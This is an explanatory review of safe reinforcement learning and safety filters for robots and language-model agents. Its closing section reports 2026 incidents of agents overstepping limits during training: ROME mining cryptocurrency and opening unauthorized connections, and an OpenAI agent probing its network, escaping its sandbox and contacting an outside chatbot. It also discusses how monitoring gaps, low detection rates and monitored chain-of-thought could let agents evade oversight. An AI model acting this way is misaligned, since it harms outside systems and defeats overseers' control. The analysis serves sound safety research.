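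A language model can almost always refuse a request, so unlike a speeding car, it rarely reaches a point where every available action is harmful. But refusing too often makes the model useless, and a refusal can do harm if someone needs urgent medical advice.

### Constrained training for robots

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. The model trained in simulated homes from a collection of 150,000 indoor scenes, where the robot had to find objects, pick them up, or do both.

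The designers wrote rules for five kinds of danger: getting stuck in corners, hitting obstacles that had moved out of view, damaging fragile objects near the target, knocking over unstable items such as a knife on the edge of a table, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation had a cost of 1, and a Lagrangian method limited the expected total cost.

This table compares the result with FLaRe, an earlier method that used reinforcement learning without a safety constraint.

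| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

Total cost over the three tasks fell by 84 percent, and the success rate rose by about 3 percentage points on average. However, the robot still had an average cost of about 8 per attempt on the hardest task, which would be unacceptable in a real kitchen if the violations involved knives or a hot stove.

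*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce it when the robot runs. It proposes adding an explicit constraint layer to the trained model, without further training.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) kept safety in the training but replaced the limit on average cost with a learned version of the safety value function that Fisac and colleagues computed for their quadrotor. In states where the network predicts that the robot can stay safe, training improves only the task reward. In other states, it improves only the safety value. RePO similarly ignores cost for safe answers, but it classifies answers by their own cost, while ShieldVLA classifies states by whether the robot can still avoid a later violation.

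Tayal and Nambi tested both methods on five simulated tasks and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violation. ShieldVLA averaged a 50 percent success rate, compared with 37 percent for SafeVLA, and its total cost was about 55 percent lower. On one navigation task, they also tried turning the same learned safety values into an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. Success fell from 54 to 33 percent and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so separating the two objectives seems to matter mainly for performance.

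ShieldVLA's cost is learned too. A vision-language model answers questions about each camera frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is moving towards it. The researchers then calibrate the combined score against a label for whether anything unsafe happened in the whole episode. People don't have to label every frame, but the robot may find situations that the vision-language model scores incorrectly. Tayal and Nambi report that smaller models were unreliable on unusual frames. When they replaced the scores with a simple collision signal, the robot had fewer violations on two of the four tasks tested but completed those tasks less often.

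### Violations that reach no one

During the reinforcement-learning stage of Safe RLHF, the reward and cost models score the answers, so nobody has to read them. A harmful answer at this stage therefore does little damage, like a crash in a simulator. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, the method aims for safety after convergence, so it applies an algorithm from safe exploration to a problem where exploration is mostly harmless.

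The main exception is the annotators, who read the answers collected for labeling. Dai and colleagues offered them regular in-person meetings to reduce stress. SafeVLA trained its robot in a simulator, and *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot-control models on outcomes that a video model predicts, including the risk of collision.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that unsafe exploration by a physical robot has consequences different in kind from those of generating text. The same is true of a language-model agent whose actions can reach the internet during training.

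*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety during training can matter for language models too, because people may evaluate or even deploy a model before training ends. The method also has to show people answers from slightly altered versions of the model to find out which changes help. The paper therefore requires every version that produces answers to meet the harm constraint.

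They use a log barrier, which adds a term to the objective for each constraint:

maximize (helpfulness) + η·log(m)

Here m is the margin by which the model meets the constraint. The slope of the added term is η/m. With η = 0.1, the slope is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 10 at a margin of 0.01, so the term pushes the model away from the limit much more strongly as the margin shrinks. The method also estimates the margin cautiously and limits each update so that it can't use up more than half of the margin. Chen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every version of the model stays within the limit if the first one does and several conditions on the model and the constraints hold.

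In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, 43.5 percent of the models produced during training with a Lagrangian method exceeded the harm limit, while none did in three runs with the log barrier. The log barrier raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, less than the 2.94 reached by the Lagrangian method.

The experiment trained only 8 parameters, yet its settings imply about 157 million simulated judgments over 300 updates. One term in the theoretical number of judgments grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling the parameters would multiply that term by 32. The constraint still limits only average harm.

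## Safety filters for language-model agents

The cost model in Safe RLHF scores an answer by its text, but the harm an answer does can depend on what people do after reading it. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, the child may choose a metal one and later put it in the microwave. A filter that looks for harmful text would not flag this advice. The chatbot could prevent the danger by specifying a microwave-safe bowl.

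Bajcsy and Fisac argue that AI safety must reason about the feedback between a system's outputs and people's responses. They put people's values in the objective, which the system pursues as well as it can, and treat people's needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as constraints that must hold at all times.

They describe the interaction as a game, much as Fisac and colleagues did for the quadrotor, with a person's behavior in place of the disturbance. The AI system looks for a course of action that avoids failure for every response within a bound the designer chooses. The bound might allow any response, or it might exclude reckless ones, such as knowingly doing something harmful. A wide bound makes the system overcautious, while a narrow one may leave out things people really do.

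Bajcsy and Fisac proved that a safety filter keeps an AI system out of failure states if the system starts in a safe state, its predictions are accurate and people's behavior stays within the limits the filter assumes. They define failure as a state in which the system judges that something may have gone wrong, so a chatbot that hurts a user without detecting the harm could satisfy the theorem.

### Failure defined by outcomes

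Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, built a filter of this kind for language-model agents, which are large language models that act through tools such as a browser or a vehicle's controls. They described it in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) and presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

The failure set contains outcomes in the world, such as a collision or a bank balance too low to cover the user's living costs. For a bank balance, the margin is the amount left after those costs. Whether a text is safe therefore depends on the situation. An order for a $300 coat is harmless if the user can spare $2,000 but harmful if the user can spare only $100.

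The agent cannot observe the world directly, so it must infer the state from its history of observations and actions. In practice, the inferred state z is the language model's internal representation of the text it has received. A learned monitor, Q(z, a), estimates the lowest margin that will follow if the agent takes action a and then does everything it can to avoid failure. If the estimate is positive, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy replaces it with the action that has the highest estimate.

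Most filters for language models, usually called guardrails, can only block an output. Pandya and colleagues object that refusing is not always safe. If an agent refuses to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle, the car will still hit it.

### The discounted safety equation

The quadrotor's computer calculated its safety value function on a grid of two variables. In the driving test below, the inferred state contains 370 × 1,024 numbers, so Pandya and colleagues trained a network by reinforcement learning in a simulator. After each action, training moves the monitor's estimate towards:

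Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)·l(s′) + γ·min{ l(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here s′ is the next state of the world, l(s′) is its margin, and z′ is the next inferred state. The term with the maximum is the best value the agent can still achieve from there.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the next margin is 2 and the best later value is −1. The estimate is then:

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × min(2, −1) = 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7

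The filter replaces the action because the estimate is negative, even though the current and next states are both outside the failure set. A guardrail that checked only the next state's margin would allow the action.

Without discounting, the estimate would be −1, the highest minimum margin the agent can achieve. But repeated updates might then fail to settle on a single solution, which standard reinforcement-learning algorithms need. Discounting fixes this but makes distant dangers look smaller. If the margin is also 2 at each earlier step and no later action can prevent the failure, the estimate rises from −0.7 to −0.43 one step earlier, −0.19 two steps earlier and +0.03 three steps earlier. The filter can therefore allow an action that makes failure certain if the failure is far enough away. With γ = 0.99, the value that Pandya and colleagues used, the estimate in this example stays negative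 up to 40 steps before the failure.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the margin changes only when the agent acts on the complete answer. Pandya and colleagues therefore treated each token as an action and applied the discount only at the end of an answer. They also let the filter choose only among tokens to which the original model gave a high probability, because a model trained purely for safety can produce gibberish. They did not use the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the original model, because it would have shifted the zero point that separates safe actions from unsafe ones.

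### Driving from a written description

Pandya and colleagues built their filter, ReGuard, from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with about 1 billion parameters. They first tested it on a simulated car that had to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. The car moved at a constant speed and could not stop. Every half second, the agent read a description of the car's position, heading and distance from the obstacles and the track's edges, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight.

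The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. For this task, Pandya and colleagues extended the equation so that a positive value also required the car to reach the goal. They first let each system drive on its own.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcomes, with exact position and heading as input | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy the system above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
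| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Language model trained on another model's judgment of each answer | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.4% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the system that received exact measurements, so a text description can carry most of the information needed for this task. But training ReGuard on text took 66 hours on one graphics card, compared with 1 hour for the system with exact measurements.

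The gap between the two copies of the language model in the second and fourth rows shows how much the training signal matters. Both learned from scores for single answers, but one copy's scores were based on the correct manoeuvre, while the other's came from a language model that was poor at recognising danger. ReGuard needed neither kind of score because it learned directly from crashes.

The comparison with the five general models is less fair. They had no training on the task, GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason, and stronger models have appeared since. The obstacles also stayed in the same places, so ReGuard could have learned this course. The experiment doesn't show how well it would protect a car on an unfamiliar course.

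As a monitor, ReGuard wrongly rejected only 1 percent of the actions from which the best policy could still have recovered, while GPT-5 rejected 94 percent. But ReGuard also let through 44 percent of the actions after which its own fallback policy failed, because it overestimated that policy's ability to recover. High overall accuracy can hide this weakness, since most actions in a typical run are safe.

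### Correction and refusal

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three language models of increasing size. For comparison, they retrained Llama Guard, a guardrail that classifies outputs as safe or unsafe, on 200,000 driving examples. The retrained version counted an action as unsafe if it would cause a failure at the next step. When it detected danger, it refused to act and the simulation stopped.

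Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended before the car crashed. With Llama Guard, the car reached its goal no more often than it did without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although Pandya and colleagues trained it only once, using the smallest model.

Adding a fallback policy to Llama Guard did not help much, even when it was the policy in the second row of the table, which drove well on its own, because the alarm came too late. In the task's description, the car moves 5 m per decision, has a turning radius of 12 m and faces obstacles with a radius of 10 m. By these figures, a car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start to turn at least 8.4 m before reaching it. A monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm only within 5 m, when steering can no longer prevent the crash.

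This is the best evidence in the paper for treating the safety of agents as a sequential problem. It separates two explanations for ReGuard's advantage, having a fallback policy and intervening early enough, and shows that a fallback policy is of little use without early enough intervention. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) similarly criticizes guardrails that assess each token or step separately, because they may detect an unsafe outcome only after the system has committed to it.

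### Shopping and advice

In the second test, the agent had to keep a shopping cart within a budget of $50 on a simulated website. It could remove at most five items before checkout. The margin was the budget minus the total price. In one example, the cart started at $68.50, so the agent was already over budget and had to recover before checkout. Removing cheap items first could use up the removals needed for the expensive ones.

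ReGuard stayed within the budget from 7 of 8 starting carts. The model it was built from and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters each did so from 5, and GPT-4o did so from 7 without special training. With only eight carts, the difference between 5 and 7 could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's result also suggests that a general model may already be able to recover in familiar situations, which would make a specially trained filter less useful there.

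The third test used the driving course again, but this time ReGuard could only advise the driver, a second language model (Llama-3.1-8B). In one version, the driver had no special instructions. In the other, it followed advice only if the advice sounded urgent, and otherwise did the opposite.

| Driver | ReGuard's role | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Failure with ReGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
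| No special instructions | Advice only when the driver's choice looked unsafe | 44.9% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| Follows only urgent advice | Advice only when the driver's choice looked unsafe | 26.4% | 41.6% | 57.1% |

ReGuard intervened on 62 percent of steps with the first driver and 72 percent with the second. Pandya and colleagues gave it the correct manoeuvre each time, so this experiment tested only whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard instead gave advice at every step, the first driver succeeded 84.9 percent of the time and the second 53.3 percent, compared with 82.4 and 42.9 percent with advice from the original 1-billion-parameter model.

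With the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote the recommended action in capital letters. This is useful when the advice is right, but Bajcsy and Fisac warn that a system able to plan around people's responses could also manipulate them against their own interests. The test also falls well short of their theory, which requires safety for every response within the bound. It used only two simulated drivers, and the one that wanted urgency still failed in more than half of the runs.

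### Barrier conditions on text generation

Other researchers apply control theory to the process of writing text. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, treat a language model's hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, as the state of a moving system. They train a classifier b(h) to be positive for safe text and negative for harmful text, then use it as a control barrier function. At each token, the filter looks for the smallest correction to the change u in the hidden state that satisfies:

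∇b(h)·u + α·b(h) ≥ 0

The first term is approximately the change in the classifier's score. If α is 0.5, a score of 0.4 may fall by at most 0.2 in this step, and a score of −0.4 must rise by at least 0.2.

The training labels apply to whole answers, so every position in a harmful answer counts as unsafe, even harmless opening words. This may help the classifier detect a harmful answer early, but it also mislabels ordinary phrases. Tran and colleagues tested the method on four families of language models with ten kinds of attack. They report that it substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving the models' scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. A direct formula for the correction made steering 58 to 79 times faster than the closest earlier method.

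Tran and colleagues assume that the filter can push the hidden state in any direction. Their model therefore has no limits on control like those of a car with weak brakes, and almost all the difficulty lies in the classifier. They state that the guarantee holds only if the learned barrier captures what the designer means by safe.

A barrier condition of this kind lets text come arbitrarily close to the limit. In October 2026, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, proposed a filter that keeps a minimum distance. Let h now be how far a toxicity score lies below its limit, and let ε be the required clearance. The filter uses a barrier Lyapunov function, such as:

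V(h) = log( h / (h − ε) )

If ε is 0.1, V is about 0.41 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without limit as h approaches 0.1. Whenever h falls below a target clearance, the filter makes V decrease. Singh and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the model, the classifier and the starting state, h never falls below the lower of the target and its starting value.

The filter was tested on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with two tokens and one attention head. Each token was a point on a circle, so the model could not write a sentence. In 150 runs, the score never crossed the toxicity limit with either this filter or an ordinary barrier filter. The median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with the ordinary one.

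The new filter still broke its minimum clearance in 1.3 percent of runs. Singh and colleagues think this may be because the proof assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a computer updates it at intervals. When they added adversarial disturbances of size 0.1, the score crossed the limit in 18 percent of runs with the new filter and 55 percent with the ordinary one. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

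Both methods evaluate the text or its internal representation. Advice to take a bowl would probably pass either filter, because it contains nothing toxic.

### Asking a language model to predict the consequences

A simpler way to predict an action's possible consequences is to ask a language model. *SafePred* (2026) describes a guardrail that does this for agents that use computers. From an analysis of failures, it concludes that such guardrails are limited by the quality of their reasoning and of the safety policy they are given.

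*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested predictive guardrails with four models on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. In the strictest setting, a language model predicted the consequences of each proposed action, and the guardrail sent the action back for revision if the prediction showed a violation. The table compares results with this guardrail to results without prediction.

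| Model | Safety score, digital tasks | Task completion, digital tasks | Tasks completed with confirmed safety, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety on the digital tasks for every model, but usually reduced task completion. On the household tasks, it helped only Gemini. It also increased token use by a factor of about 6.3 on the digital tasks and 3.2 on the household tasks.

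When the agents received the predictions only as advice, they often changed their actions without making them safer. On the digital tasks, they changed 88 to 95 percent of the actions for which they consulted a prediction, but safety improved in at most 20 percent of the cases measured.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also found that some of the safety benefit remained after they deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of it may come from making the agent reconsider, whether or not the prediction is correct. Predictions also became less reliable further into the future, where a guardrail that looks ahead should be most useful.

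These results do not directly contradict those of Pandya and colleagues, because ReGuard learned from the outcomes of many simulated runs. But they suggest that prompting a capable model to think ahead is a poor substitute for such training.

### What the designer has to supply

Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor started with a computed safe set and never crashed in its first experiment. ReGuard started with almost random actions and learned from its failures, which did no damage because every collision and overspent budget was simulated. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no simulator with reliable safety outcomes. A simulated shop needs little more than prices and a cart, but a simulator for an agent that manages a company's email would have to predict how employees, customers and other software respond.

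The designer must also supply the margin function. Distance and money are easy to measure, but a confidential document is either secret or leaked. A designer could set the margin to +1 before a leak and −1 afterwards, and the safety equation would still apply. But the margin would not change as the agent got closer to a leak, so training would have to produce many leaks before the monitor learned to predict them.

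Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for definitions of failure: rules written by designers, common sense extracted from language models, users' own statements (such as a warning about an allergy), and needs inferred from a user's behaviour. The last three rely on interpretation, so a learned margin could have the same weakness as the cost model in Safe RLHF and give high scores to dangerous states. ReGuard learns one fixed definition of failure, so a user with different needs would require a different filter.

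Even a correct margin function can give the wrong result if the inferred state leaves out something important. Suppose a user needs to keep $200 in the bank, and the agent wants to spend $250. The agent's history suggests a balance of $1,000, but a rent payment that it doesn't know about may have reduced the balance to $300. The margin after the purchase is $550 if the balance is $1,000, but −$150 if it is $300. Pandya and colleagues note that a strict definition of safety would require every world state consistent with the agent's history to be safe, but for simplicity their main formulation uses a single estimate of the state.

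ReGuard has no formal guarantee, though its paper points to statistical methods that could bound its error rate after training. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances for learned filters in the foreseeable future, and these would not rule out rare disasters.

Stronger guarantees are possible for physical machines. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend using the language model as a slow supervisor that sets goals and limits, while a fast controller with established guarantees moves the machine and a filter checks the supervisor's outputs. If the model mistakenly told a car to drive faster, the car's stopping distance would still limit its speed. Du and Chan identify the widespread lack of formal stability proofs for such combinations as the field's central open problem. The arrangement also requires a controller that engineers can certify, which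 an agent that sends email or edits files usually lacks.

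## Unauthorized actions during frontier model training in 2026

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, increasingly work as agents that run code, search for information and operate other software. Developers train them for this partly by reinforcement learning on a very large number of tasks. Each attempt normally takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to contain the effects of the agent's actions. An agent that escapes its sandbox can interfere with real computers while it is still learning, whereas harmful text written during Safe RLHF reaches almost no one.

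The best-known breach of 2026 occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, this happened during cybersecurity evaluations rather than training, and the models were running under reduced safeguards. Two other incidents occurred during reinforcement learning, one in the training of an open-source agent called ROME and one at OpenAI in September.

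### Unrequested actions by ROME

*Let It Flow* (Wang et al., 2025) describes training ROME to write software and carry out other computer tasks. The researchers first learned of a problem from a firewall rather than from the training data. The firewall flagged the training servers for trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred over several runs, they compared the alert times with their records of the agent's activity. The unusual traffic coincided with episodes when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Neither action was requested in any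 task or needed to complete one.

Wang and colleagues responded by sorting the unsafe behaviour in their logs into categories and building new training and test scenarios from them. Having people watch every action, as Saunders and colleagues did with Atari games, would hardly have been possible, because the team's software can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. If 10,000 agents each took one action every 10 seconds, and a person needed 0.8 seconds to judge an action, as in Pong, 800 people would have to be watching at any moment. Judging code takes much longer than judging a frame of Pong, so even more people would be needed.

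### OpenAI's incident of September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI model in training had to use a set of clues to find information about the author of a blog post. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to have access to the live internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives OpenAI's account of what happened next.

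The search tool returned unrelated results, and the agent's attempts to use other search engines failed. The agent then guessed that the question came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's data in the stored copy of the web and searched it for the answer. When that failed, it tested its network access, found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and in the other four the agent asked how to reach more of the web.

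According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

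OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services, and the monitoring system had underrated the severity of some. Sometimes an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking had counted as a sign that it had not reached outside the sandbox, even though its requests had.

OpenAI's incident report dates the incident to September 20, and the company says it resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. Some press reports, such as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, give the date as September 2, which is probably a misprint.

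### Exploration or a faulty objective

These incidents could be cases of unsafe exploration, which Amodei and colleagues use to mean harm done through lack of knowledge. OpenAI said that the reward in the September run already penalized the behaviour correctly, so the objective may not have been at fault. ROME's behaviour also fits this reading, because mining cryptocurrency did not help it complete its tasks. The alerts followed no clear pattern in time, whereas actions that training rewarded should have become steadily more common.

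Alternatively, the agents may have been competently pursuing a faulty objective. Each step the September agent took was a plausible way to get the answer after the previous one had failed, not a random action, and rewarding correct answers encourages this kind of persistence. OpenAI classes behaviour that circumvents restrictions as misalignment, a failure of the model to behave as its developers intend. Wang and colleagues call ROME's actions "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" suggests this second explanation, since computing power and outside access are useful for many goals, but "side effects" suggests the first.

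Even a correct penalty can leave the training objective faulty, because training can penalize only the violations it detects. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 5 for each detected violation. It has a 20 percent chance of finding the answer by permitted means and an 80 percent chance with prohibited outside help, so the help adds 0.6 points on average before any penalty. If the monitor detects every violation, cheating leaves the agent 4.4 points worse off on average. If it detects only 10 percent, the expected penalty is 0.5 points and the agent gains 0.1, so training will reinforce the violation. The objective the agent learns from therefore depends on the detection rate, even when the written rule stays the same.

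The first reading seems to fit ROME better, and the second seems to fit the September incident better. Counting violations over a run would test this more directly. If the penalty is effective, accidental violations should become rarer, while violations that earn reward should persist or become harder to detect.

The two readings call for different remedies. Better containment can protect others while an exploring agent learns, but if the reward favours violations, containment alone leaves the agent with a reason to keep looking for gaps. In the corridor with a cliff, an agent behind a perfect filter likewise never had to stop proposing the fatal step. Those proposals were harmless because the filter blocked them all, whereas a sandbox with an undiscovered gap could let a violation through.

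### Pauses in training

OpenAI had slowed its training before the September incident. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had committed in its internal policy to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

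In the same announcement, OpenAI described wider monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

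Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios reported on August 19 in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The company later delayed by six weeks the pretraining of new frontier models, the stage in which they learn from large amounts of text. Anthropic said it decided this independently of any security incidents, according to the Greek magazine InfoCom in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

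After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It decided never to resume training the model involved. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services had let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, without live internet access.

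The company said its tests had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. There could still be routes that are difficult to find or that a monitor would notice only after an agent had used them.

On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organizations that evaluate AI safety, also reported several new weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

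### Comparison with a safety filter

OpenAI describes its measures as layers of defence, so comparing them with the parts of a safety filter is an interpretation. The comparison helps show which parts of the quadrotor's protection have a counterpart in frontier training.

| Part of the method | Quadrotor | Frontier training run |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Touching the floor or the ceiling | Unauthorized access, data theft, destructive actions |
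| Limit on what the system can reach | The room | Sandboxes and network restrictions |
| Check | Value function, calculated from a physical model | Automated monitors that judge the agent's activity |
| Fallback | Action that best preserves the safety margin | Stopping the run |
| Model of the environment | Equation of motion with a bound on its error | No validated model |
| Safe set | Computed from the model | No set of states shown to be safe |

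Isolating a model in a sandbox resembles the bounded exploration that Amodei and colleagues described, in which an agent explores only where mistakes do little harm. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI explains that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain at that stage that the model will behave as intended. But unlike the floor beneath the quadrotor, a sandbox is software, and the agent may be able to exploit flaws in it.

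Monitoring checks actions, as a safety filter does, but it can come too late to prevent harm. Fisac and colleagues' filter switched to the fallback policy before the quadrotor left the safe set. Under OpenAI's August rules, the target was an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system first detecting worrying activity. After the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could therefore send a great many messages in the hour or so before a pause.

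Detection can take far longer without good monitoring. Mediafax also reports that an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorized access to an Australian health-services portal on June 18. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on August 11, while reviewing its models' past activity.

The fallback has improved most clearly. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop any model in its research infrastructure. The company's description, *Control Room*, gives a maximum delay of 35 seconds between the decision to stop a job and the end of the model's output. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* that the software running a model must request permission before the model can produce output. If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. This design is sound because a fault in the safety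 system stops the models instead of leaving them unsupervised.

In September, the run ended about 2 hours and 48 minutes after the agent's first contact with the chatbot. With the same alert, the new system and an immediate decision by the reviewer, it would have ended less than 19 minutes after that contact. Almost all of the remaining delay would come from detecting the violation. Pandya and colleagues found in driving tests that a good fallback policy helps little if the alarm comes too late, and the same applies here.

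Stopping is a better fallback for a training run than for a car on a motorway, because the main loss is time and computing power. However, stopping cannot retrieve data that has already left the sandbox or undo changes to someone else's computer.

The largest difference is in the last two rows of the table. Nobody has a model comparable to the quadrotor's equation of motion for a research cluster, its software and the outside services it might reach. OpenAI therefore tests its restrictions by having agents attack them, which can reveal a gap but cannot prove that none is left.

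If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the chance of success per attack is below about 0.3 percent. In a training run with a million similar attempts, up to 3,000 could still succeed. This estimate assumes that the agent in training is no better at finding gaps than the agents used in the tests, but training is meant to make it more capable.

### Safety cases for training runs

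When engineers cannot prove that a system is safe, they often write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). AI researchers adopted it much later, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) included training among the activities that a safety case could cover.

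On September 28, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because models gain new abilities as they improve, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines recommend cleaning up the training tasks and penalizing attempts to exploit them, so that training does not reward violations. They also recommend stronger sandboxes, live monitoring and records that an agent cannot alter, to contain violations that still occur. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the automated graders that determine the reward should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Otherwise, training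 might teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors that read this reasoning, much as a language model can learn to exploit a cost model in Safe RLHF.

Feakins and colleagues argue that work on frontier AI safety cases has concentrated on whether a finished model is safe to release. They compare this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on testing. OpenAI's proposal partly addresses this criticism by moving the safety argument to an earlier stage. But its guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into separate stages, because decisions made at one stage affect the risks at the next.

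They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes paperwork that confirms a decision already made. OpenAI's guidelines try to prevent this, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The guidelines let each of several senior managers veto a run and make those in charge of it answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews, though all of these people would still work for the company that wants to train the model.

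The safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Two layers can provide strong protection if they fail independently. If isolation failed in 1 percent of runs and monitoring missed 10 percent of those failures, only 1 run in 1,000 would have an undetected breach. But if the sandbox's designers overlooked a route, the monitor may not recognize it either. The first assumption was false, and OpenAI found other cases in which alerts were rated too low or misread, which casts doubt on the second.

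The safety case showed which assumption had failed, and OpenAI stopped its other runs because they might depend on the same assumption. Fisac and colleagues' quadrotor did something similar when its measurements contradicted the bound on the disturbance, but it switched to the fallback policy automatically, in mid-flight.

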